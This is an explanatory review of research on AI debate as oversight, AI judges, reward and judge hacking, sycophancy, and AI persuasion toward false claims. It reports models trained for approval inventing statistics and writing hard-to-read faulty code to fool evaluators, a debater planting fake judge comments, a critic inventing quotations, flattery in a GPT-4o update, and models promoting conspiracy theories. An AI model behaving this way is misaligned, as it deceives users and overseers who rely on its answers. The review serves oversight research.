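After the debate, judges were right about 58% of the time, which is 16 percentage points better than before it but only eight points better than random guessing. Accuracy began below 50% because the researchers designed each false statement to fit a common misconception and made sure that about half of the judges held it. Someone who knew this could have reversed each judge's first answer and been right 58.7% of the time, slightly more often than the judges were after the debate.

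The 57.6% figure is also imprecise. With 92 participants, a standard 95% range for the true accuracy runs from about 47% to 67%, so the likelihood ratio could be anywhere from 0.9 to 2. The experiment is good evidence that debate moved people towards the truth, because a split of 19 changes to four is unlikely to be luck, but it doesn't show that they ended up more accurate than chance.

A judge's verdict is more informative if you also know what the judge thought before the debate. Of the 23 people who changed their minds, 19 (83%) ended with the right answer, compared with 34 of the 69 (49%) who didn't. A change of mind was so informative partly because more people had started out wrong than right. In Rahman and colleagues' study, where most judges started out right, the pattern was reversed, and about 63% of changed verdicts and 73% of unchanged ones were correct.

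Judges' confidence also helps predict whether they are right, at least after a debate. Carro and colleagues pooled people who had read a debate in several of their experiments. Overall, these people were right 61.3% of the time. The 27.6% who gave a confidence of at least 85 were right 75% of the time, a likelihood ratio of 3, while the rest were right only about 56% of the time.

The same level of confidence is a much weaker sign that a judge is right after a consultancy than after a debate. After a consultancy, judges' average confidence rose from 57 to 73, while their accuracy fell slightly. After a debate, their confidence rose less, from 58 to 68, and their accuracy rose too.

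Rahman and colleagues also found that debate made judges' confidence more realistic than consultancy did. They measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a judge's stated probability and what turned out to be true, so lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies. Always saying "50%" would score 0.25, so even after a debate, the judges' stated confidence was only slightly more useful than no opinion. This was because judges who said they were over 80% sure were wrong much too often.

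### Voting and discussion

Combining several verdicts gave Carro and colleagues their best results. They put together 72 groups of three people who had read the same debate and worked out what each group would have decided by majority vote. The vote was right in 31 groups (43.1%) before the debate and 45 (62.5%) afterwards. When they gave more weight to more confident judges, the figures were 33 (45.8%) and 47 (65.3%).

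A verdict that is right 65.3% of the time has a likelihood ratio of about 1.9. Weighting votes by confidence may not have contributed to this accuracy, since it changed the final result by only two groups out of 72, and the debate improved the weighted and unweighted votes by 14 groups each. The final accuracy is close to what we would expect from pooling alone, because if three independent judges are each right 60% of the time, the majority will be right 65% of the time.

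The voters never met, but in a separate experiment, groups of two to four people read a debate and then discussed it online for three to ten minutes. Their accuracy was 52.0% before the debate, 63.0% after it, and 62.2% after the discussion. In another version, each person discussed the question with two AI models that argued for opposite answers, and accuracy rose from 54.3% after the debate to 57.1% after the discussion. Neither kind of discussion clearly changed accuracy, but after both, people were much more confident than they had been before the debate.

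These groups did less well than the students who discussed the Linda puzzle. The students could check a proposed solution for themselves, but nobody can work out by reasoning alone what the American government did in the 1970s, so discussion adds little if no one in the group knows.

### When AI models judge

Developers would like AI models to do most of the judging, because people are slow and expensive. Carro and colleagues had several models judge the same debates that people had read. All of these models scored lower than the debater on standard tests.

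| AI judge | Right before the debate | Right after it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the rise in accuracy for GPT-5.2 and the fall for Gemma, a very small model, are clearly more than chance. Most of the models already knew the answers, so they had little to learn from a debate and could be misled by it. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives judges information they lack, which would explain why people gained and most of the models didn't. This fits the results of Elasky and colleagues, who found no gain where the critic had no advantage over the judge.

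To make the models more like people with prior opinions, the researchers instructed them to hold either a true or a false general belief about the topic. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 50.3% to 60.1% after the debate, and GPT-4o's from 53.8% to 60.9%. But Claude Sonnet 4's answers followed its assigned belief more closely after the debate, so its accuracy rose from 91% to 93% when the belief was true and fell from 13% to 8% when it was false.

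Rahman and colleagues had better results when they gave GPT-4o the age, politics and COVID-19 beliefs of their human judges. After a debate, these imitation judges were right up to 78.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the people themselves and 69.8% for GPT-4o with no assigned identity. Carro and colleagues used a similar method, but their AI judges were no more accurate than people. They think the difference may depend on how strongly an assigned belief overrides what a model already knows. Their instructions also told the models to hold the belief sincerely but revise it if the arguments were good enough, which a model may have treated as conflicting demands.

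Carro and colleagues then had panels of AI judges discuss each debate. In panels containing only copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority were much more likely to change their answers than judges in the majority, and minority judges changed their answers more often when they were right. In panels of three, a lone judge abandoned a right answer 25.8% of the time and corrected a wrong one 17.7% of the time. In panels of seven, the figures for minority judges were 16.5% and 8.6%. Judges with the right answer were, if anything, more confident than those with the wrong one.

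The panels are only weak evidence that wrong positions are generally more persuasive, which would be a serious problem for debate. When the panels combined different models, the pattern was reversed. In mixed panels of seven, minority judges who were wrong corrected themselves 27.8% of the time, while those who were right gave way 11.1% of the time. Among the copies of Claude, the difference was no longer clear once the researchers adjusted for each side's confidence. The wrong judges may also have held out longer because the model followed the instruction to believe something false more persistently than the instruction to believe something true.

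## Does training for approval teach models to persuade?

Most of the experiments with human judges used AI debaters that hadn't been trained on the judges' verdicts. When developers do use verdicts as a reward, training makes whatever the judge approves more common, including wrong answers.

Suppose a model answers half of its questions correctly, and the judge approves 80% of those answers. Another 30% of its answers are clumsy mistakes, and the judge approves 10% of them. The other 20% are mistakes with convincing explanations, and the judge approves 90% of them. In each round of training, developers keep the approved answers and train the model to produce the three kinds of answer in the same proportions as in the approved set.

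| Rounds of training | Right answers | Clumsy mistakes | Convincing mistakes | Answers approved | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 30% | 20% | 61% | 42% |
| 2 | 66% | 1% | 33% | 83% | 89% |
| 10 | 43% | 0% | 57% | 86% | 90% |
| 20 | 19% | 0% | 81% | 88% | 90% |

Training helps at first because clumsy mistakes disappear. But convincing mistakes also become more common, and they eventually outnumber right answers because the judge approves them slightly more often. The approval rate rises throughout, so developers who watched only that number would see steady progress while accuracy fell from 66% to 19%.

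The judge applies the same standards in every round, but approval soon stops being evidence that an answer is right. After two rounds, the judge approves 80% of right answers and 89% of wrong ones, a likelihood ratio of 0.9. If the judge had approved 95% of right answers, right answers would instead have slowly replaced the convincing wrong ones.

A model that wins approval with convincing mistakes is reward hacking, and more specifically judge hacking, since its reward is the judge's verdict.

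### Fooling human evaluators

As in the robot experiments, the reward usually comes from a model that predicts people's ratings. An AI system can exploit this reward model without fooling anybody. For example, one system learned to write summaries that scored well on an automatic measure but were barely readable, so anyone who looked at them could reject them.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) could also teach models to fool people.

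In the reading task, a model with 7 billion parameters chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and wrote an argument for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators experienced in reading and question-answering had three minutes to decide which answer was right and could consult the passage. In the programming task, another small model wrote a program, and ten students had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could run the program and write their own tests. Evaluators in both tasks earned more for correct decisions.

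Wen and colleagues used two rewards for the reading task. One came from a model that predicted how people had judged arguments in Khan and colleagues' experiments. The other came from a model that predicted which chatbot answers people preferred on a public comparison website. In the programming task, a program earned the reward if it passed the problem's two easiest tests. The researchers chose this rule because evaluators in a pilot study had relied on simple tests, writing an average of 2.4 for each program.

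| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after training | Wrong answers accepted, before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, predicted chatbot preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, predicted verdicts on arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

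After training, the models' answers were correct hardly more often than before. The last column covers only the questions that a model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it got wrong doesn't explain the rise in false acceptances. When there are two answers to choose from, an error rate of 58.5% is worse than guessing. In the first row, even an evaluator who accepted every right answer would have had a likelihood ratio of 2.1 before training and 1.4 after it.

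Both versions of the reading model invented evidence, but the trained one did it better. In one case, the trained model supported a wrong answer about academic publishing with made-up economic statistics, and the evaluator cited the statistics as a reason to agree. Its arguments were also more consistent, while the untrained model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other.

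The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so evaluators had to rely more on their own tests. Its faulty programs often passed all of those tests. On one problem, its program passed 26.8% of the official tests and the untrained model's passed 58.3%, but the evaluator's tests caught only the untrained model's mistake.

Evaluators made more mistakes after the model was trained for approval, but not because they tried less. They used the full three minutes in the reading task both before and after the training, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the models became more accurate, and their remaining mistakes fooled people much less often.

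Wen and colleagues also tried detecting deception from a model's internal activity. The method was almost perfect at catching a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it was little better than guessing at identifying wrong programs from Wen and colleagues' own model. They note that they studied only two tasks, asked only whether an answer was correct, and didn't test how evaluators' ability affects the results.

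### What the model had not read

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll present the main challenge to these results. They found that the training code for the reading task cut each story to a few hundred words. They estimate that 86% to 88% of the shortened stories no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models received none of the story.

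So the model usually couldn't work out the right answer, and the reward models couldn't check it. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, the model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time. They suggest it had learned to pick a letter and invent support for it.

They then retrained a newer model, Llama 3.1, gave both it and the reward model the full story, and let the model reason before answering. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance. They don't count this as reward hacking, because they define reward hacking as reward going up while accuracy goes down. But the model may still be learning to persuade if reward rises while accuracy stays flat.

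Chandna and colleagues retrained only one of the three versions and didn't repeat the human evaluations. In the programming task, they found that the experiment's code had cut off about a third of the problems and limited the length of the model's programs. The model may have written dense code to fit that limit, but they didn't retrain it to check. They accept that rewarding human approval can create a reason to mislead people, and dispute only how well this experiment shows that happening under ordinary training.

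Wen and colleagues said they limited the reward models' information on purpose, because people with little time can't check a long article either. But that explains only why the reward models weren't given the story. The concern in scalable oversight is a model that has more knowledge than its judge, whereas this model often lacked the information it needed to be right.

The new analysis doesn't change the finding that human evaluators accepted more wrong answers after the model was trained, but it makes the experiment weaker evidence about models that could have earned the same reward by answering correctly. Neither team tested a model that had read the whole story and learned from a judge who hadn't.

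### Does approval make chatbots flatter people?

Many researchers also blame training on human preferences for sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter users or agree with them even when they are wrong. If people rate agreeable answers higher, training will make a model more agreeable. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues that collecting more preferences can't solve this, because a person's choice between two answers doesn't show whether they preferred one for being better or only for agreeing with them. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) instead proposes changing the training so that it can't increase agreement, while keeping the model otherwise as close as possible to what ordinary training would produce.

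In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three families of open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, after each stage of training to see when sycophancy appears. They measured whether a model agreed with a user's opinions, told people what they wanted to hear about personal problems, or gave up a right answer when a user objected.

Most of the sycophancy was there before preference training began. Models first learn to predict text and then to copy example answers. After that second stage, their sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they would be after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points, and lowered it or left it unchanged in the other five.

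One of the largest increases came even later, in a final stage of training that rewarded answers a program could check. During that stage, the share of answers in which a model called OLMo 3 agreed with the user's opinion rose from 81.8% to 93.5%. So a model can become more agreeable without being rewarded for approval.

These results don't entirely rule out training for approval as a cause of sycophancy. Some of the example answers may have come from older models that had already learned from people's preferences. The models were also small, and larger chatbots may have learned from other kinds of feedback. But sycophancy in a finished chatbot isn't enough to show that training for approval caused it.

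### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The company began withdrawing the update a few days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Other changes involved the model's memory of past conversations and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI's earlier, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. A user can give a reassuring answer a thumbs-up long before finding out whether the advice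 was good.

The update generally did well on the company's automated tests, but none of the tests used to decide whether to release it specifically measured sycophancy. The company also tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. That trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so it could have favored the same agreeable answers that the training had rewarded.

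Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The company gave more weight to the favourable numbers and released the update. It later called this the wrong decision and said it would add sycophancy tests and be willing to block a release over testers' concerns.

The OpenAI case shows that a leading developer could release a model with this problem while following its normal procedures, which none of the laboratory experiments can show. But OpenAI made several changes at once and published no comparison with a model trained without the thumbs-up reward, so its explanation of the cause is plausible but unconfirmed. It also gave no figures for how often users accepted false claims. Wen and colleagues could compare answers to the same questions before and after training and check every answer, but only with small models and paid evaluators.

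Users and paid evaluators may also reward different things. A student paid to find bugs has a reason to reject a faulty program, while someone asking about a personal problem may just want reassurance. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on users' feedback has led a deployed system to mislead people, but doubt that we can infer much from this about training on paid evaluators' verdicts.

### Adding an opponent

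*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) tested whether a judge is more accurate when the models that learn to persuade it also face an opponent. An earlier attempt to train debaters, in 2023, hadn't significantly improved judges' accuracy.

Their debaters were models with 8 billion parameters each that had read a story the judge couldn't see, as in the earlier hidden-text experiments. The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo that the researchers had trained to imitate human judges' verdicts, partly because the original model agreed with a lone consultant 72% of the time. Each debater's reward was the judge's final confidence in that debater's answer.

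Training the debaters to win raised the judge's accuracy by four percentage points. Arnesen and colleagues also trained consultants to persuade the judge without an opponent, but the judge didn't become more accurate as the consultants improved. Unlike the reading model in the disputed experiment, these consultants had read the whole story, so they had the information needed to answer correctly. But the researchers assigned the answers they had to defend, and half of those answers were wrong.

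Most of debate's advantage disappeared when the judge read two consultants arguing for opposite answers. Even then, training the consultants more in persuasion didn't make the judge more accurate. Arnesen and colleagues assigned the debaters their answers and measured only the judge's accuracy, so their experiment couldn't show whether debate teaches a model to give better answers.

Wells and colleagues (2026) examined this question using competition mathematics. One copy of a model proposed a solution, and another copy criticised it. A much smaller model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, judged whether the solution was correct. For comparison, the researchers trained one model to convince the judge without a critic and another using the right answers.

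All of these methods made the proposed solutions more accurate. Debate did better than training without a critic, but worse than training on the right answers. When the researchers used a judge as capable as the debaters, the methods hardly differed.

The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In a longer version of the debate, it would agree that a solution was correct, then call it wrong in the final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. The judge started rejecting many correct solutions, and its verdicts became much less accurate after the first 50 training steps.

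The solutions kept improving anyway, probably because a correct solution was still more likely to win approval than a wrong one. This fits Elasky and colleagues' point that rejecting a right answer does less harm in training than accepting a wrong one. Wells and colleagues are cautious about the result because they trained each version only once and put more effort into the instructions for debate than into those for the comparison without a critic. Google DeepMind adds that the model could already solve most of the problems before training, and thinks this is why the researchers limited how long it could reason.

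### Google DeepMind's mathematics experiment

In August 2026, Google DeepMind published *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, which used stronger models and harder problems. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, an AI judge provides the reward. The researchers trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The judge stayed the same throughout, and the model being trained soon became better at the problems than the judge.

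One copy of the model, Alice, solved a problem, and another, Bob, criticised her solution. The judge voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was correct. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's was the rest. In the baseline, Alice had to convince the judge, but there was no Bob to criticise her solution. The researchers used the right answers only to measure accuracy, except in a separate comparison where they used them to set the reward.

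| Source of Alice's reward | Highest accuracy on new problems | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| Judge, without Bob | 72.6% | Accuracy fell |
| Judge, after hearing Bob | 74.7% | Accuracy stayed near its peak |
| Right answers | 77.3% | Accuracy levelled off |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the baseline and training on the right answers:

(74.7 − 72.6) ÷ (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 45%

The improvement is small, and the researchers think it matters more that accuracy didn't collapse. If nobody knows the right answers, developers can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so they don't know when to stop training.

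Without Bob to criticise her, Alice learned to put fake comments from the judge or a critic in her solutions. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained them. The judge's written assessments shrank from around 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Alice didn't develop this habit when Bob was there, though she still skipped steps and sometimes declared a problem faulty.

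In another experiment, the researchers trained the models on only a fifth of the problems. Training on right answers then helped much less on new problems, but Alice's ability to please the judge carried over better. The researchers suggest that the judge makes the same mistakes across many questions, while mathematical skills are more specific. If so, a trick that Alice learns from a few problems could work on many others.

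Two changes meant to help the judge without adding Bob made things worse. Asking the judge to choose between two solutions led to faster reward hacking, and asking Alice to write short numbered steps lowered her accuracy.

Some of debate's advantage may come from slower training. The debate runs used training steps a quarter of the usual size, and only about half of each batch trained Alice to solve problems. Slower training could delay reward hacking, but it is less clear why it would raise her best accuracy. The researchers trained the baseline three times, debate four times and the comparison with right answers only once.

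### When the critic cheats

Bob influenced the judge by often finding real gaps in Alice's reasoning, but also by complaining about trivial ambiguities in the problem. He frequently admitted that Alice was right early in training, but rarely did later. One version of his instructions told him to confirm correct solutions, but he learned to attack them because training rewarded him when Alice lost.

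At first, Bob won almost every debate by writing at length, and Google DeepMind reports that Alice's accuracy collapsed. To stop this, the researchers had to limit his criticisms strictly, to at most 150 words, which may not leave him enough room to explain a subtle mistake.

After training, the developers would use only Alice's first answer, so Google DeepMind doesn't require Bob to be honest. It compares him to a lawyer who argues a case as strongly as possible whether or not the client is guilty. Debate works if his attacks force Alice to give correct and well-supported solutions. But if Bob can win just as easily against a correct solution, Alice has less incentive to give one.

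Bob was more dishonest when the researchers prevented the judge from reasoning privately and limited its response to fewer than 50 words. He invented quotations and falsely accused Alice of misreading the question. Letting Alice reply nearly restored Alice's accuracy to the level she reached with the normal judge. Alice also used capital letters and accusations in her reply, so the extra turn improved the verdicts but did not make the debate honest.

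The researchers rewarded Bob whenever the judge reached the right verdict, to test whether he could learn to convince it of the truth. He made slow progress, even though he could learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones when they rewarded only that. The judge's verdicts may have been too hard to shift, or too inconsistent, for him to learn how to change them.

Researchers also disagree about whether Bob, the critic, needs training. When Google DeepMind used a critic that didn't learn, Alice did no better than without one. According to Google DeepMind, Gould and colleagues (2026) found that criticism helped but that improving the critic added little. Gould's team had the model produce several responses and selected the best, which only approximates training.

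### Questions without an answer key

These experiments were possible in mathematics because the researchers could check every final answer. They could see that Alice was becoming less accurate even as the judge approved more of her solutions. Without an answer key, they would have seen only the rising approval, and the training would have looked successful.

Suppose a hospital asks Alice how to divide a scarce treatment between younger and older patients. Bob can correct a survival rate, but he can't calculate how much weight a patient's age should have. The judge might reject a good answer because Bob makes it sound heartless, or accept a bad one because it makes the hospital's existing policy look good. Google DeepMind expects AI judges to have much more trouble separating persuasive arguments from sound ones on questions like this.

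The experiment has limits even within mathematics. The judge had to decide whether Alice's final answer was correct, and Alice could reach a correct answer by faulty reasoning. If Bob found a mistake, the judge might still have had to solve the whole problem to find out whether the answer was wrong, which is work that debate is supposed to spare the judge.

None of the debate-training experiments used human judges during training. Google DeepMind expects developers to use current AI models to judge the next generation, while people design the rules of the debate and check the results. To test this on questions without a definite answer, it suggests training with a small judge and measuring progress with a more capable AI judge. But if both judges gave high scores to the same flattering or confident answers, reward hacking would look like improvement.

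## How readily do AI systems convince people of false claims?

Someone who asks a chatbot a question and decides whether to believe the answer hears only one side, as does the manager who rates a model's list of contract clauses, or any judge in a training run without a critic. Researchers can measure how strongly such a judge's acceptance indicates that a claim is true by having an AI system argue for true claims in some conversations and false ones in others. The likelihood ratio is the acceptance rate for true claims divided by the rate for false ones. The consultancy sessions in the debate experiments produced a few such ratios, and persuasion researchers have run larger experiments of the same kind.

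### Right and wrong quiz answers

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), Liu, Salvi and colleagues recruited 1,242 people online. Of these, 180 took a ten-question quiz alone, and 708 took it while chatting with a persuader, who was either another participant or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each question had two answers, and the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right one or the wrong one. Quiz takers earned money for right answers, and human persuaders earned money when quiz takers chose the assigned answer.

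| Persuader | Right answers chosen when the persuader argued for them | Wrong answers chosen when the persuader argued for them | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (quiz taken alone) | 70.2% | 29.8% | 2.36 |
| Paid human | 78.0% | 37.6% | 2.07 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 44.9% | 1.84 |

Claude was more persuasive than the paid humans, whether it argued for right or wrong answers. It made people 12 percentage points more likely to choose a right answer and 15 points more likely to choose a wrong one. An answer people accepted from Claude was therefore weaker evidence of the truth than one they chose alone. Rejections became more informative, as they did when Cai and colleagues gave explanations to AI judges. Quiz takers rejected 55.1% of the wrong answers Claude argued for and 17.6% of the right ones, a ratio of 3.1.

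Liu and colleagues also report how often people complied with the persuader, and on that measure the ratio is 1.94 for Claude and 2.41 for human persuaders. The finding that persuasion weakened the evidence therefore holds on both measures for Claude, but not for human persuaders. A follow-up with DeepSeek v3 and a partly different set of questions gave a similar result, with a ratio of about 3.0 for people working alone and about 2.0 for those who heard DeepSeek's arguments.

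People became somewhat harder to mislead as the quiz went on. Claude's success in arguing for wrong answers fell by about 1.6 points per question, while its success in arguing for right ones hardly changed. Quiz takers who had stayed at least 80% sure of a right answer while Claude argued against it were less likely to follow Claude afterwards.

### What a change of mind is worth

Many of those quiz takers would have chosen the persuader's answer anyway. To measure changes of mind, researchers have to ask people what they think before the conversation. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) did this with 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, such as whether a billiard ball is rougher than the Earth would be if shrunk to the same size. People got about half of the questions right on their own, then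 discussed five of the questions with an adviser. The adviser was usually OpenAI's GPT-4.5 or GPT-5, with instructions to argue for an assigned answer and permission to lie.

Jones and colleagues pooled 677 conversations in which the person had started out disagreeing with the model, and in which its earlier record gave no clue to whether it was right this time. The models won people over in 81% of the conversations where they argued for the truth and 71% of those where they argued for a falsehood. The likelihood ratio of a change of mind is therefore:

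0.81 ÷ 0.71 ≈ 1.14

If the model's claim had a 50% chance of being true beforehand, the person's change of mind raises that to about 53%.

Starting from even odds may overstate the chance that the model's claim is true, because the judge's first answer is also evidence. Suppose a judge who is right 80% of the time disagrees with a model that is equally likely to argue for either answer. The model's claim then has a 20% chance of being true. If the judge gives in, that chance rises only to about 22%, so the judge's first answer is still more likely to be right.

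People's confidence in their first answer made a large difference. This table's second and third rows are estimates from a statistical model that Jones and colleagues fitted to all of these conversations.

| Conversations | Persuaded of true claims | Persuaded of false claims | Likelihood ratio | Probability after a change of mind, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 677 | 81% | 71% | 1.14 | 53% |
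| Person 50% sure of their first answer | 83% | 82% | 1.01 | 50% |
| Person 90% sure of their first answer | 77% | 60% | 1.28 | 56% |

People who were right and confident were much harder to persuade than people who were right but unsure. Among people who were wrong, confidence made little difference. This suggests that true claims had an advantage mainly when people knew something that contradicted the false argument. When people were unsure, which is when a supervisor most needs help, a change of mind was almost no evidence that the new answer was correct.

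Jones and colleagues also tested whether people would learn to distrust an adviser that kept getting things wrong. In one experiment, GPT-4.5 argued either always for the right answer or always for the wrong one in each person's first four conversations. In the fifth, it argued against the right answer that the person was most sure of. People's confidence in these answers averaged 95%.

| Share who gave up the right answer in the fifth conversation | Model right four times | Model wrong four times |
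|---|---|---|
| People saw the correct answer after each conversation | 67% | 21% |
| People never saw the correct answers | 38% | 48% |

People who saw the correct answers learned which advisers to trust, but this also made it easier for an adviser with a good record to mislead them. In the same way, a model that is reliable on questions developers can check could become more convincing on questions they can't. People who never saw the correct answers gave up a right answer 38% of the time with one kind of adviser and 48% with the other, a difference that could be due to chance.

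Much of the persuasion came from the model's arguments. Of the people who received only the wrong answer, without reasons, 17% accepted it, compared with 42% of those who had a conversation with the model.

In the last experiment, the adviser was either GPT-5 or another participant. GPT-5 persuaded 78% of people of true claims and 63% of false ones, a ratio of 1.24. Human advisers persuaded 65% and 33%, a ratio of 1.97. The difference between these ratios could be due to chance, but it is plausibly real, because human advisers often struggled to defend a false answer, and some gave up or never really argued for it. GPT-4.5 also occasionally abandoned a false position, usually after the person it was advising had resisted, but GPT-5 never did so in 702 conversations. As models get better at following instructions, honest judges may no longer be helped by advisers giving up on false claims.

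### Conspiracy theories in both directions

Much of the optimism about AI persuasion comes from work on conspiracy theories. According to Liu and colleagues, *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) showed that conversations with GPT-4 reduced belief in many such theories, including the idea that the moon landings were faked. *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, from ADL, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, also reports a lasting reduction. But these experiments only tested whether an AI system could talk people out of false beliefs, and the results would have been the same if it could persuade them of false claims just as easily.

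Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested whether an AI model could raise or lower people's belief in conspiracy theories, using 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a theory they were unsure about, such as that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be true. The AI then argued either for or against the theory, and the participant rated it again. An automated fact-checker classified 91% of the theories as false and only 2% as true.

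| Model | Change in belief when it promoted the theory | Change in belief when it argued against the theory |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o with instructions to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

Except in the third row, shifts towards true beliefs were not consistently larger or smaller than shifts towards false ones. Average shifts aren't acceptance rates, so they don't give a likelihood ratio directly. But if people move about as far towards false beliefs as towards true ones, a shift is weak evidence of whether the belief they moved towards is true.

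In the first experiment, shifts of at least 40 points were about 2.3 times as common when the model argued against a theory (16% of people) as when it promoted one (7%). Promotion persuaded many people that a theory might have some truth to it, while debunking led a smaller number to abandon their belief in one almost entirely.

GPT-5.2 behaved differently from the other models. When Costello and colleagues instructed it to promote a theory, it argued against the theory in 62.5% of conversations and refused in another 15.6%. Belief in the theory fell by an average of 14 points.

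The instruction to use only accurate arguments worked similarly on GPT-4o, but less strongly. It reduced the effect of promotion by about two-thirds without clearly weakening the case against the theories. In about 15% of the conversations where the model was supposed to promote a theory, it didn't, and it often argued against the theory instead. When it did promote a theory, it still raised people's belief, although only about 6% of its checkable claims were clearly false. It could mislead people by choosing which true statements to make.

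This remedy depends on the model correctly identifying which claims are true and following the instruction. It protects less if the model is mistaken, or if training has rewarded it for winning approval with claims it fails to identify as false.

People's ratings of the conversations could also mislead a developer. In the first experiment, participants rated the strength of the arguments for conspiracy theories at 4.11 out of 5 on average, and the arguments against them at 3.84. A developer who used those ratings as a reward would have trained the model to promote conspiracy theories. This pattern may not be general, because the models that argued against the theories received higher overall ratings in a pooled analysis of all four experiments.

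### How long the effects last

After each conversation that promoted a theory, Costello and colleagues told participants that the AI had misled them, and a second AI rebutted the first one's false claims. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 19.2 points, leaving people about six points less convinced than at the start. One participant's belief in the aircraft theory went from 49% to 99% and then down to 10%.

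Everyone received this correction immediately, so nobody knows how long the false beliefs would have lasted without it. Experiments that followed people for longer measured other effects. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) found that two months after talking to a debunking AI about conspiracy theories on the first attempt to assassinate Donald Trump, people were less receptive to similar theories about the second attempt. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) found that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect on people's political opinions remained a month after the conversation. If false factual beliefs fade at a similar rate, the verdict a judge gives straight after a conversation, which is the one training would use, would often differ from the one they would give a month later.

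### Does more persuasive mean less accurate?

Hackenburg and colleagues ran three experiments to test how well AI models could change the views of 76,977 people in Britain on 707 political issues. They also checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models made. The experiments can show how making a model more persuasive affects the accuracy of its claims. They can't compare persuasion towards truth with persuasion towards falsehood, because political opinions usually have no correct answer.

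The most effective of eight strategies was to give people plenty of facts and evidence. Models told to do this moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. But when a March 2025 version of GPT-4o used this strategy, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% when it used others.

Hackenburg and colleagues also measured the effects of four other changes. The two that clearly made models more persuasive also made them less accurate:

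| Change to the model | Effect on persuasion | Effect on the share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Picking each reply with a reward model that predicts persuasion | +2.3 points | −2.2 points |
| Training the model to copy persuasive conversations | +0.3 points (within chance) | +4.9 points |
| Replacing an August 2024 version of GPT-4o with the March 2025 one | +3.5 points | −12.5 points |
| Telling a fact-giving model to make facts up | −0.7 points (within chance) | −2.5 points |

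The method in the first row is the closest to training for approval. The reward model was trained on earlier conversations to recognize which replies changed people's minds, and it was then used to choose the best of at least 12 candidates at each turn. It never rewarded inaccuracy, but the chosen replies contained more claims, and a larger share of them were wrong.

The last row suggests that the false claims weren't what persuaded people. Models that deliberately made up more facts were no more persuasive, and once Hackenburg and colleagues controlled for the total number of claims, additional false ones didn't help. They think inaccuracy is probably a by-product of packing in so much information. This is only partly reassuring for a judge, because false claims don't seem to make a model less persuasive either.

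Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that a model designed to be as persuasive as possible would shift opinions by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average model they tested. It would also make about 22 checkable claims per conversation, of which 30% (six or seven) would be inaccurate. The average model made about six, of which 16% (about one) were inaccurate.

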